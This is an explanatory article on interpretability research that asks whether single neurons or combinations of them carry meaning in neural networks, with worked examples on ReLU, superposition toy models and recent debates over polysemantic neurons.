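# Single filters or combinations of filters: which directions in a neural network's feature space are meaningful

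## Filters, directions and what "meaningful" can mean

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "fireboat". It processes the photograph through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent by adjusting the network's weights over many labelled photographs until the scores come out right, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network has learned. Some examine the numbers one at a time, assuming that each represents a feature of the image, such as an edge at a given angle or a dog's ear. Others expect to find the features only in particular combinations of the numbers.

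### A layer as a block of numbers

Most work on this question concerns convolutional networks, in which each layer has a set of filters. A filter is a learned detector, a small array of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter, arranged by position, form a channel, and the layer's channels together form a block of height × width × channels. For example, one of the middle layers of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the standard test network in this field, has 14 × 14 positions and 512 filters, so its block holds 100,352 numbers for a single photograph.

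*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways to slice such a block. A single number in it is the activation of one neuron, meaning one filter at one position. One filter's activations at all positions form a channel. The activations of all the filters at one position form an activation vector, whose 512 numbers describe one patch of the photograph. Many researchers use "neuron" loosely to mean the whole filter.

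Activation vectors lie in activation space, which has one axis for every filter. Suppose a network has three filters, which respond to black-and-white images, mosaics and fur, and a patch of black-and-white mosaic gives the vector (3, 4, 0). The direction (1, 0, 0) is axis-aligned, because it involves only one filter. The dot product of the patch with this direction (multiply entry by entry, then add) is 3, which is the first filter's output. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is off-axis, because it mixes two filters with fixed weights, and its dot product with the patch is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A colour mosaic with the vector (0, 5, 0) scores 4 on the mixed direction, and an ordinary black-and-white photograph with (5, 0, 0) scores 3. All three vectors have the same length, so the mixed direction does favour the black-and-white mosaic, but the other two images also score fairly high. In *Feature Visualization*,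 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined real neurons in a similar way, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron to get a picture of a black-and-white mosaic.

Nothing in the geometry favours the original axes. We can replace them with (0.6, 0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are also perpendicular and of length one. In the new coordinates the black-and-white mosaic becomes (5, 0, 0), the colour mosaic (4, 3, 0) and the black-and-white photograph (3, −4, 0). This rotation preserves every distance between patches (the two mosaics are still √10 apart), and a following layer with suitably rotated weights would compute exactly what it computed before. In a purely linear network, any set of axes would therefore work equally well. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) remarks that it is not obvious mathematically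 why a feature should line up with an individual neuron.

Real networks are not purely linear. InceptionV1 and many others apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each neuron separately, which sets negative outputs to zero. No filter in such a network could have produced the −4 in the rotated photograph.

### How to look at a direction

The simplest way to find out what a direction responds to is to run a large set of images through the network and keep those whose activations have the highest dot product with that direction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this as a search for the images x that maximise ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activations and v is the direction. If v has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, the search returns the images that most activate unit i. It works just as well for any other v, so both sides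 of the dispute can use it.

The other method, feature visualisation, makes an image instead of finding one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the dot product, adjusts all the pixels to increase it, and repeats. The target can be one neuron at one position or a whole channel. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that excite the filter strongly but don't resemble anything recognisable. Practitioners therefore penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. Stronger constraints give more attractive images, but when a model trained on photographs is used to help generate the image, it becomes hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which came from the helper model.

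A dot product can also be large only because the activation vector is long, not because it points in the right direction. For example, the vector (0, 10, 0) would score 8 on the mixed direction above, higher than the black-and-white mosaic. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a fix that multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

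Top photographs and optimised images can both mislead, but in different ways. A top photograph also contains things that merely accompany the cause of the high activation, while an optimised image leaves those out but tends to show a single case of what activates the filter. For one InceptionV1 filter, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first got an image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The top photographs supported this, as one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

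Sometimes no single description covers everything a filter responds to. Filter 55 of the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A filter that detects dogs' heads from every angle is not polysemantic, even though it responds to many different-looking images, because they all show dogs' heads. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported hidden neurons that respond to unrelated features, including one whose optimised image repeatedly came out as a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

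### Reading a feature and writing it

A "direction" can be used to read a feature or to write one. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation vector with a direction to get the feature's strength. Writing a feature means adding a vector to the activations in proportion to that strength. The same direction works for both if the network writes all its features along perpendicular directions, but generally not otherwise.

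*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) gives a two-dimensional example, a layer with two filters. One feature, of strength y, adds y·(1, 0) to the activations, and another, of strength ε, adds ε·(1, 1). With y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the activation vector is (2.5, 2). Its dot product with (1, 0), the direction in which the network writes y, is 2.5 instead of 0.5, because it includes the other feature's contribution. The dot product with (1, −1) is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and it would equal y for any ε because (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1). If the other feature's direction changed, the direction for reading y would have to change too, even though the network would still write y along (1, 0).

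The strength ε also has a reading direction, (0, 1), which returns 2. The network writes y on the first filter alone, but reading it requires mixing both filters. The second filter alone is enough to read ε perfectly, even though the network writes ε across both. Whether a feature corresponds to one filter or a mixture can therefore have two correct answers for the same feature, one for writing and one for reading.

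The vocabulary can mislead newcomers. Kindermans and colleagues call the reading vector a "filter", which here does not mean a channel, and the writing vector a "pattern". Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call them decoding and encoding directions, respectively.

In a real network, researchers usually find a reading direction by training a linear classifier to separate activation vectors with the feature from those without it; the classifier's weights are the direction. The writing direction is the covariance of the activation vector with the feature's strength, divided by the variance of that strength. For a feature that is either present or absent, this equals the mean activation vector with the feature minus the mean without it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared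 the two directions. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, so that they could compare each image's activations with and without the feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the classifier weights separated the two groups better, but the difference of means was closer to the direction in which adding the feature moved the activations. "The direction for timestamps" could therefore mean either one.

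### How the question arose

Early attempts to interpret hidden layers assumed that the axes of the feature space, which correspond to single units, were meaningful. In older computer vision, engineers designed features by hand, and each one, such as a colour histogram, had a meaning of its own. Black and colleagues describe a similar view in neuroscience, the "neuron doctrine", which was dominant for about a century. Under this doctrine, researchers sought to explain nervous systems through the responses of single cells and their roles in larger circuits. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that inspecting units one by one assumes that they form a "distinguished basis". They rejected this assumption because they found random combinations of units as easy to interpret as single units, and they concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole.

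In 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* framed the disagreement as two hypotheses that an experiment could distinguish. The first is that interpretable directions are common, and single units are interpretable only because most directions are. In that case, randomly rotating the axes should make no difference to how interpretable the coordinates are. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual and training aligns them with the axes, so rotation should make the coordinates harder to interpret.

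*Feature Visualization* came out the same year and supplied the language that most later work uses. It treated both neurons and combinations of neurons as vectors in activation space, and asked whether the axes should be any more interpretable than other vectors. It admitted to having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and was unsure whether particularly meaningful ones existed. *Activation Atlases* later compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet and their common combinations to words. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the deliberately speculative claim that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are often but not always single neurons.

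Directions may be too simple a unit of meaning. Doubling an activation vector leaves its direction the same, but it may push some neurons in later layers across their ReLU threshold, which changes the direction of the later activation vector. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They infer that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of activations, which the directions view does not specify, and they propose studying regions of activation space instead. They also grant that some directions have a clear meaning, and the dispute over single filters and mixtures is about which directions those are.

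### Three senses of "meaningful"

A direction can be meaningful in three senses. First, people may be able to understand it. Olah and colleagues define a meaningful feature as one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Second, separately trained networks may share it, which would suggest that it comes from the task or the data rather than from chance in one training run. Third, the network may use it in its computation, so that the final scores depend on the activations along it.

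Evidence that a direction is meaningful in one of these senses may not be evidence that it is meaningful in another. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 filters detect curves. Four concern what activates the filters: optimised images, the photographs that activate them most, synthetic curves, and photographs rotated gradually until one filter stops responding and its neighbour starts. The other three concern weights: the incoming weights form a recognisable method for detecting curves, filters for circles and spirals in later layers use the curve filters' output, and weights set by hand to follow the same method largely reproduce the filters' behaviour. A filter could pass the first four tests even if later layers did not use its output.

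In the two-filter example, a researcher can read y even if the network doesn't use it. If the later layers take only the second filter's output, their weights on this layer are (0, 1). The direction (1, −1) still reads y without error, and its top images may be clear. But increasing y adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the activations, and the dot product of (0, 1) with (1, 0) is zero, so the scores don't change. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use the reading direction to locate a concept in an image, and test its influence by shifting the activations along the writing direction. Shifting them along (1, −1) instead would change the second filter's output and make it look as if the network used y. For single units, the usual test is ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring the damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) treats a unit's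 contribution to classification as a separate question from whether the unit matches a concept.

A filter can also matter to the network without having a simple description. The later layers of InceptionV1 receive the output of the cat-and-car filter just as they do that of any other filter. Such filters make the weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. A filter may also be hard to describe because, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns, a network may learn abstractions for which people have no words.

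Whether networks share a direction is a separate question. Two networks may both detect dogs' heads, but one may do it with a single filter and the other with a combination of several. Filters in two networks may also be correlated across thousands of photographs and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would be highly correlated on ordinary pictures because dogs have fur.

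## The case for single filters

The case for interpreting filters individually depends on the nonlinearity between a network's layers. A ReLU acts on each filter's output separately, so rotating the filter axes produces a different network. People who favour single filters argue that training is therefore likely to align features with those axes.

### What a ReLU does to a rotation

Suppose two layers have no nonlinearity between them. The first multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to give h = W₁x, and the second multiplies h by W₂. If we replace h with Rh, where R is a rotation matrix, and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, the output is still W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x. The network's scores are then the same on every image, so they don't favor one set of axes over another during training, and a researcher has no reason to expect the first coordinate of h to stand for anything. The same holds in a convolutional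 network if R mixes the channels in the same way at every position.

With a ReLU in between, the second layer receives ReLU(h). Its weights can undo the rotation only if rotating and then applying the ReLU gives the same result as applying the ReLU and then rotating, which it doesn't. For example, the ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

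An invertible change of axes commutes with ReLU only if it reorders the axes and rescales them by positive factors. Suppose a matrix A satisfies ReLU(Ah) = A·ReLU(h) for every h. Setting h to (1, 0, 0, ...) shows that the first column of A has no negative entries, and the same goes for the other columns. When h is (1, −1, 0, ...), the right-hand side is the first column, and the left-hand side is the first column minus the second, with negative entries set to zero. The two sides are equal in a given row only if at least one of the two columns has a zero there. Repeating this for every pair of columns leaves at most one non-zero entry in each row. If A is also invertible, it has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, and all of these entries are positive.

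Such a matrix can only reorder the neurons (a permutation) and multiply each one by a positive number. Neither change matters much for interpretation, because renumbering the filters changes only their names, and doubling a filter's output makes no difference if the weights applied to it are halved. An activation of 10 on one filter therefore isn't necessarily stronger than a 5 on another. Both changes leave the set of axes the same. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the training treats them differently from rotated versions of them.

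### Why features might settle on the axes

None of this shows that the axes are meaningful. A further claim is that applying nonlinear functions to each neuron separately encourages independent features to line up with single neurons. Black and colleagues call this the "privileged basis" hypothesis and trace it to work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2021 and 2022.

The proposed reason is that a ReLU can then apply a threshold to each feature without disturbing the others. For example, a layer might collect evidence about dogs' ears and wheels, with positive numbers for evidence in favour and negative numbers for evidence against. Later layers need information only about what is present. A patch with an ear and no wheel gives (1, −1). If each feature has its own filter, the ReLU returns (1, 0), which keeps the evidence for an ear and drops the evidence against a wheel.

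If the network instead stores the features at 45 degrees to the axes, the result depends on the direction of rotation. An anticlockwise turn gives the vector (√2, 0), and the unwanted −1 gets through, as above. A clockwise turn gives (0, −√2), and the ReLU sets both entries to zero. The evidence for the ear is then lost along with the evidence against the wheel, and no later weights can recover it. Each filter also has its own bias, a constant added before the ReLU that sets how strong the evidence must be for the filter to respond. With one feature per filter, the network can raise this threshold for ears without changing it for wheels.

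If this is right, changing the nonlinearity should change how many neurons are interpretable. Anthropic tested this in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, by replacing the activation function of the MLP neurons, the units in the feed-forward blocks, with a softmax linear unit (SoLU). SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax weight, which is the exponential of that input divided by the sum of the exponentials across the layer. It turns an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps almost all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four loses three quarters of it.

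*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work, reports that replacing an ordinary activation function with SoLU raised the share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. This is better evidence than more examples of interpretable neurons, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect. But SoLU may also make some already obscure features even harder to find, according to the same summary, so part of the gain could come from moving what is hard to interpret elsewhere in the network. The 35% figure also shows that most neurons had no obvious interpretation under the ordinary activation function.

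### The cost of mixing

James Whittington and colleagues gave a second reason in 2022, based on constraints that apply to both brains and artificial networks. Neurons cannot have negative activity, and activity uses energy. Under these constraints, they argued, the most energy-efficient way to represent independent factors is to give each its own neurons.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose two independent factors each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. A neuron that carries only the first factor needs a baseline of 1 to avoid going negative, so its activity is either 0 or 2, and its mean squared activity is 2. A second neuron for the other factor brings the total to 4. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries the sum of the factors divided by √2, and the other carries their difference divided by √2. Each of these signals can fall as low as −√2, so each neuron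 needs a baseline of √2. The mean squared activity is then 3 per neuron, or 6 in total. The rotated code holds the same information and keeps the same distances between inputs, but its total mean squared activity is 50% higher because each mixed neuron needs a baseline high enough for the case in which both factors push it down at once.

The argument depends on the factors being independent. Suppose that only one factor is ever active, so that the possible pairs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely. Total squared activity then averages 3 for the separate code and 2 for the mixed code, so the argument favours mixing. Features of real photographs are rarely independent; dogs' ears, for example, usually appear with fur. The argument also requires enough neurons to give each factor its own, and a network under some pressure to keep its activity low. A ReLU guarantees that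 outputs are never negative, but standard training usually penalises large weights, which limits activity only indirectly. Whittington's argument therefore gives a reason to expect some alignment with the axes, but how much depends on the data and the training.

A theorem also shows that when the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, harder tasks push independently trained networks towards the same single units.

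### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, defended single neurons in an essay with this title, published on 15 October 2026. He was arguing partly against his own earlier work, since he had co-authored *Zoom In*, which used the cat-and-car filter of InceptionV1 as an example of polysemanticity. thezvi quotes the essay's argument in four steps in *I Can See Everything*.

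The first argument is that networks learn by one principle rather than two. Cammarata contrasts two explanations for neurons that seem to respond to several things. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, would put unrelated features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Generalisation would group features because the network treats them as similar. He now thinks generalisation explains nearly everything, through a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

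Cammarata's main example is the cat-and-car filter itself. He looked again at its top images for a single thing they might have in common, and decided it was a V shape. This interpretation makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the filter also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it fires for V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push it the other way. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. In a large language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the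 Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

These cases show that researchers can mistake their own lack of imagination for disorder in the network, but they may not refute superposition. All the images share the V shape, so one description covers them. "Do it yourself" and "iy" share no such property and are connected only by a chain of intermediate steps, and a long enough chain can connect almost anything. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a similar objection. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Even the V shape may not fully describe what its filter detects. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the filter does still detect cats and cars,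 with the V shape as their common feature.

The second step is that modern models and tools make neurons much easier to understand than most people expect. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which thezvi quotes, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, sometimes with a few minor uses close to it. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, which can be positive or negative in such models.) He estimated that about 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and thinks that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One of these neurons tracks the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative.

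thezvi warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI interpreted in 2023. The warning is fair, because the 1.7% comes from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. For that model, Hindustan Times reports a new figure of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. This is still a huge increase, but the new tools may not account for all of it. "One main meaning" may be an easier standard than the one the earlier project applied, and a description of the main meaning can leave out the weaker activations.

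A bigger problem is that these percentages alone don't show that axes are special. An audit counts how many neurons make sense to the auditor. To show that neurons do better than random mixtures of neurons, it would need the same count for the mixtures, with equally good tools and an equally imaginative auditor. If 90% of random directions also turned out to have "one main job", the figure would reflect how readily the auditor finds meaning more than any special property of the axes.

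The third step is that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand. Cammarata compares the work to a crossword, where each solved clue limits the possible answers to its neighbours. He infers that explaining a whole network may be easier than pulling out one vague concept, such as deception, whose parts probably have a fine structure that nobody can guess in advance. This third step depends heavily on the second, because a wrong answer in a crossword can lead to wrong answers next to it. The fourth step, which he labels highly speculative, is that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

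Nanda has a different worry about that last step. According to Hindustan Times, the concern is that researchers may explain part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have some further role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A good description of a single neuron can therefore miss what it means in combination with others. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical companion paper had not yet appeared at the time of the press reports.

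### Practical reasons

Someone who doubts these arguments may still want to start with single filters, because the list of filters comes with the network and is the same for everybody. A layer with 512 filters has 512 of them to examine, but even a layer with two filters has infinitely many directions, so anyone who wants to study combinations has to choose some. That usually means training or fitting another model on the activations, deciding how many directions it should return, and then working out which findings come from the network and which from the fitting.

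Weights also connect individual filters. Suppose a later filter takes input from two earlier ones with activations a₁ and a₂. Ignoring spatial positions, its output is ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the bias. If the earlier filters detect windows and wheels and the later one detects cars, we can read from the weights how much each input contributes, and from the bias how much evidence it takes to activate the car detector. The equivalent formula for an equal mixture of two later filters has two ReLUs, each with its own weights and bias, so the mixture has no single threshold.

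*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the hope in similar terms: if each neuron corresponds to a simple concept, researchers might read the network's algorithm directly from circuits of neurons. If the neurons have no short descriptions, researchers first have to transform the activations into something more interpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through the MLP neurons of language models.

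Convenience is a good reason to look at single filters first, but it isn't evidence that the network's features are in single filters. A researcher who looks only at single filters won't find out what combinations of them represent.

### Special axes can still carry several features

The main argument is weakest in the step from "the ReLU treats these axes differently" to "each axis carries one feature". *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates these claims. A unit can carry more information about some property than a random direction does, which makes its axis special, and still respond to several other things.

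Black and colleagues show a filter in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' noses and metal poles, and perhaps boats. They also show a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Someone might quickly see what the noses and poles have in common, but the commas and adjectives look harder to connect. The ReLU argument does not settle whether single filters are the meaningful directions, since both networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and the apparent mixtures arose anyway.

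The threshold can even help a network to mix features. In an example from the same paper, one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each neuron outputs 1 for anything on its list, a car detector in the next layer can add the two outputs, subtract 1.5 and apply a ReLU. A car wheel activates both neurons, so the detector outputs 0.5. A cat ear or a dumbbell activates only one, so the result is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Because the ReLU removes this interference, the network can represent car wheels with a mixture of two neurons with no obvious drawback.

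The trick fails if a cat's ear and a dog's nose appear together, because they also activate both neurons. How well it works depends on how often features occur together, as does the harm from mixing described above. With a ReLU, a network benefits from keeping features on separate neurons when they need separate thresholds, but it can share neurons between features that rarely occur together. The rotation argument is a proof about the architecture, so it doesn't establish which of these effects is stronger in a given network.

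### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

The argument also doesn't cover the residual stream, an important part of a transformer. Each block adds its output to this running vector, and later blocks read from it. The stream has no ReLU or similar function of its own. If we rotate it, we can rotate the weights that write to it and read from it to match, much as in the linear example, so there is no obvious reason for its axes to be special. The normalisation step before each block complicates this slightly, because it can rescale coordinates separately.

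De Varda and colleagues nevertheless found that the original axes of the stream match those of other language models slightly better than randomly rotated axes do, though the best rotation does far better than either. The original axes' advantage over random ones mostly develops during training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, it averaged 0.003 on a correlation scale before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

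One proposed cause is Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights in most language models. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus argued for it in 2024. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how the error responds to each weight. If the coordinates are rotated, the step rotates with them. Adam instead scales each weight's update separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so on the first step all the updates are about equally large. Ignoring sign and overall size, a gradient of (4, 1) leads to a step along (1, 1). Rotating the same gradient anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives roughly (2.1, 3.5), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (√2, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step, so training with Adam depends on the axes even where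 the architecture does not.

This explains how the axes could become special, but not why they should be meaningful. An optimiser that treats coordinates separately could equally produce a few coordinates with unusually large values and no clear interpretation. de Varda and colleagues suggest a possible link. Adam also scales the weights that carry the output of MLP neurons into the stream, and if one coordinate of the stream gets most of its input from a few of these neurons, it may share their tuning. They leave testing this to future work.

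Even people at Goodfire who are enthusiastic about single neurons don't expect them to explain every part of a transformer. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the company's chief technology officer Dan Balsam describes the MLP parts as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention, which moves information between words.

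## The case for combinations of filters

There are three reasons to look at combinations of filters, and each calls for a different remedy. Some filters respond to several unrelated features, and researchers have to split them. Some filters respond to nearly the same thing as each other, and researchers may want to merge them. A layer may also represent more features than it has filters, in which case regrouping the filters isn't enough, and researchers need more directions than there are filters.

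### Filters that respond to several things

In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reported "poly-semantic" neurons in GoogLeNet, which represent more than one idea, such as "cat" and "car". One remedy it proposed was to rotate the set of directions to separate the ideas.

Suppose one filter outputs 1 for a cat and 1 for a car, while a second outputs 0 for a cat and 1 for a car. The first output minus the second is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. It is still 1 if both are in the picture, because the outputs are then 2 and 1. The direction (1, −1) therefore detects cats, which neither filter does alone.

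The strength of this argument depends on how many filters really are polysemantic. If the cat-and-car filter detects a V shape, as Cammarata now thinks, then subtracting the response to cars would only make it worse at detecting Vs. Even if a filter does have unrelated meanings, there may be no combination of filters that separates them. For example, if every filter in the layer responded as strongly to cats as to cars, no choice of weights could tell the two apart.

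### Filters that fire together

GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which respond to slightly different levels of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings. Someone who wants to know why the network labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever" may not care which detector fired. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, many channels are so highly correlated that it is most useful to think of them as one unit. Other channels hardly respond to a given photograph, and an overview can ignore them.

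This argument is mainly about how much people can take in. Nobody can read 100,352 numbers for every photograph, and "floppy ear" is a better summary than a list of ear detectors. But the article acknowledges that any grouping loses information. If the network uses droopiness to tell two breeds apart, a merged ear unit hides the feature that decided the label. Filters can also fire together because their features occur together in photographs, even if later layers treat them differently.

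### More features than filters

The third reason is that a photograph can contain far more things worth detecting than a layer has filters, which is perhaps 512. This would apply even if researchers had perfect descriptions of every filter. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on invented data to find out when superposition occurs.

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

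h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The i-th column of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. The network uses Wᵢ both to write the feature into h and to read it out again. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is the sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j. This sum is the feature's own strength times the squared length of Wᵢ, plus leakage from every other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to Wᵢ. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on features that the experimenters marked as important.

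Without the final ReLU, such a network does best with features of unequal importance by keeping the m most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only two features when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

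The opposite pairs show why the ReLU matters. Suppose two features share a single dimension, one along +1 and the other along −1. If only the first is active, at full strength, the readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the network recovers both strengths exactly from one number. If both features are active, they cancel out and the network loses both.

So sharing causes problems only when features are active together, and sparsity makes that rare. With five independent features at 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs contain no active feature, 33% contain exactly one, and only 8% contain two or more, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity. Elhage and colleagues argue that many real features are sparse, since most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head.

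### Five features on a pentagon

The pentagon's five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, and we can take each to have length one. The dot product of two directions is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart. A bias of −0.31 sets a threshold of 0.31. The table gives the readings when the active features have a strength of 1.

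| Active features | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° only, before threshold | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0° only, after | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144°, before | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0° and 144°, after | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72°, before | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 0° and 72°, after | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

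When one feature is active, its two neighbours each receive 0.31, which the threshold removes. The threshold also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, but slightly longer directions make up for this. With a length of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.45, the active feature reads 0.99 and its neighbours still read zero. Elhage and colleagues saw trained networks make the same kind of adjustment. However, the threshold also removes any feature with a strength below about 0.31, even when it is the only active one.

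When two active features are 144 degrees apart, each reads as zero, and the inactive feature between them reads as 0.31. A cleverer way of reading the features wouldn't help, because the sum of the two active directions is exactly the middle direction multiplied by 0.62. The same two numbers can therefore come from either two strong features or one moderate feature.

Two neighbouring features, by contrast, both come out at 1.00, so it matters which features are neighbours. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always appear together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and otherwise side by side. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. When there was room for only one of two correlated features, a and b, the network kept their average direction, (a + b)/√2, and dropped the difference.

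These results complicate the case for merging filters. When the toy networks have enough dimensions, training separates features that occur together more fully than other features. Two filters that fire together in an image classifier may therefore carry a distinction that the network preserves. Merging them is safer if the network had too few dimensions to separate the features and kept only their average, but then there might not be two filters to merge.

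Real layers have room for far more features than a plane does. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, compared with 0.31 for neighbours on the pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space also grows exponentially with its dimensions. Interference still adds up, but about fifty unrelated features would have to be active at full strength before their combined leakage onto another feature typically reached 0.31.

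### From directions to polysemantic neurons

The pentagon alone is not evidence for or against single neurons being meaningful. The toy network's output depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same if we rotate the two hidden axes, so the network has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues created one by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

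When each feature was active at least half the time, each of the five most important features had its own neuron. When features were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, the top three still had their own neurons, but the remaining two neurons represented three features. One of these features activated both neurons, and the other two activated one each. Below 10%, all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

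The best evidence in the toy models for a compromise between the two views is that the same ReLU produced both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, sometimes in the same network, depending on how common and important the features were. If image classifiers behave similarly, frequent and important features should tend to have their own filters, while rare ones should share filters.

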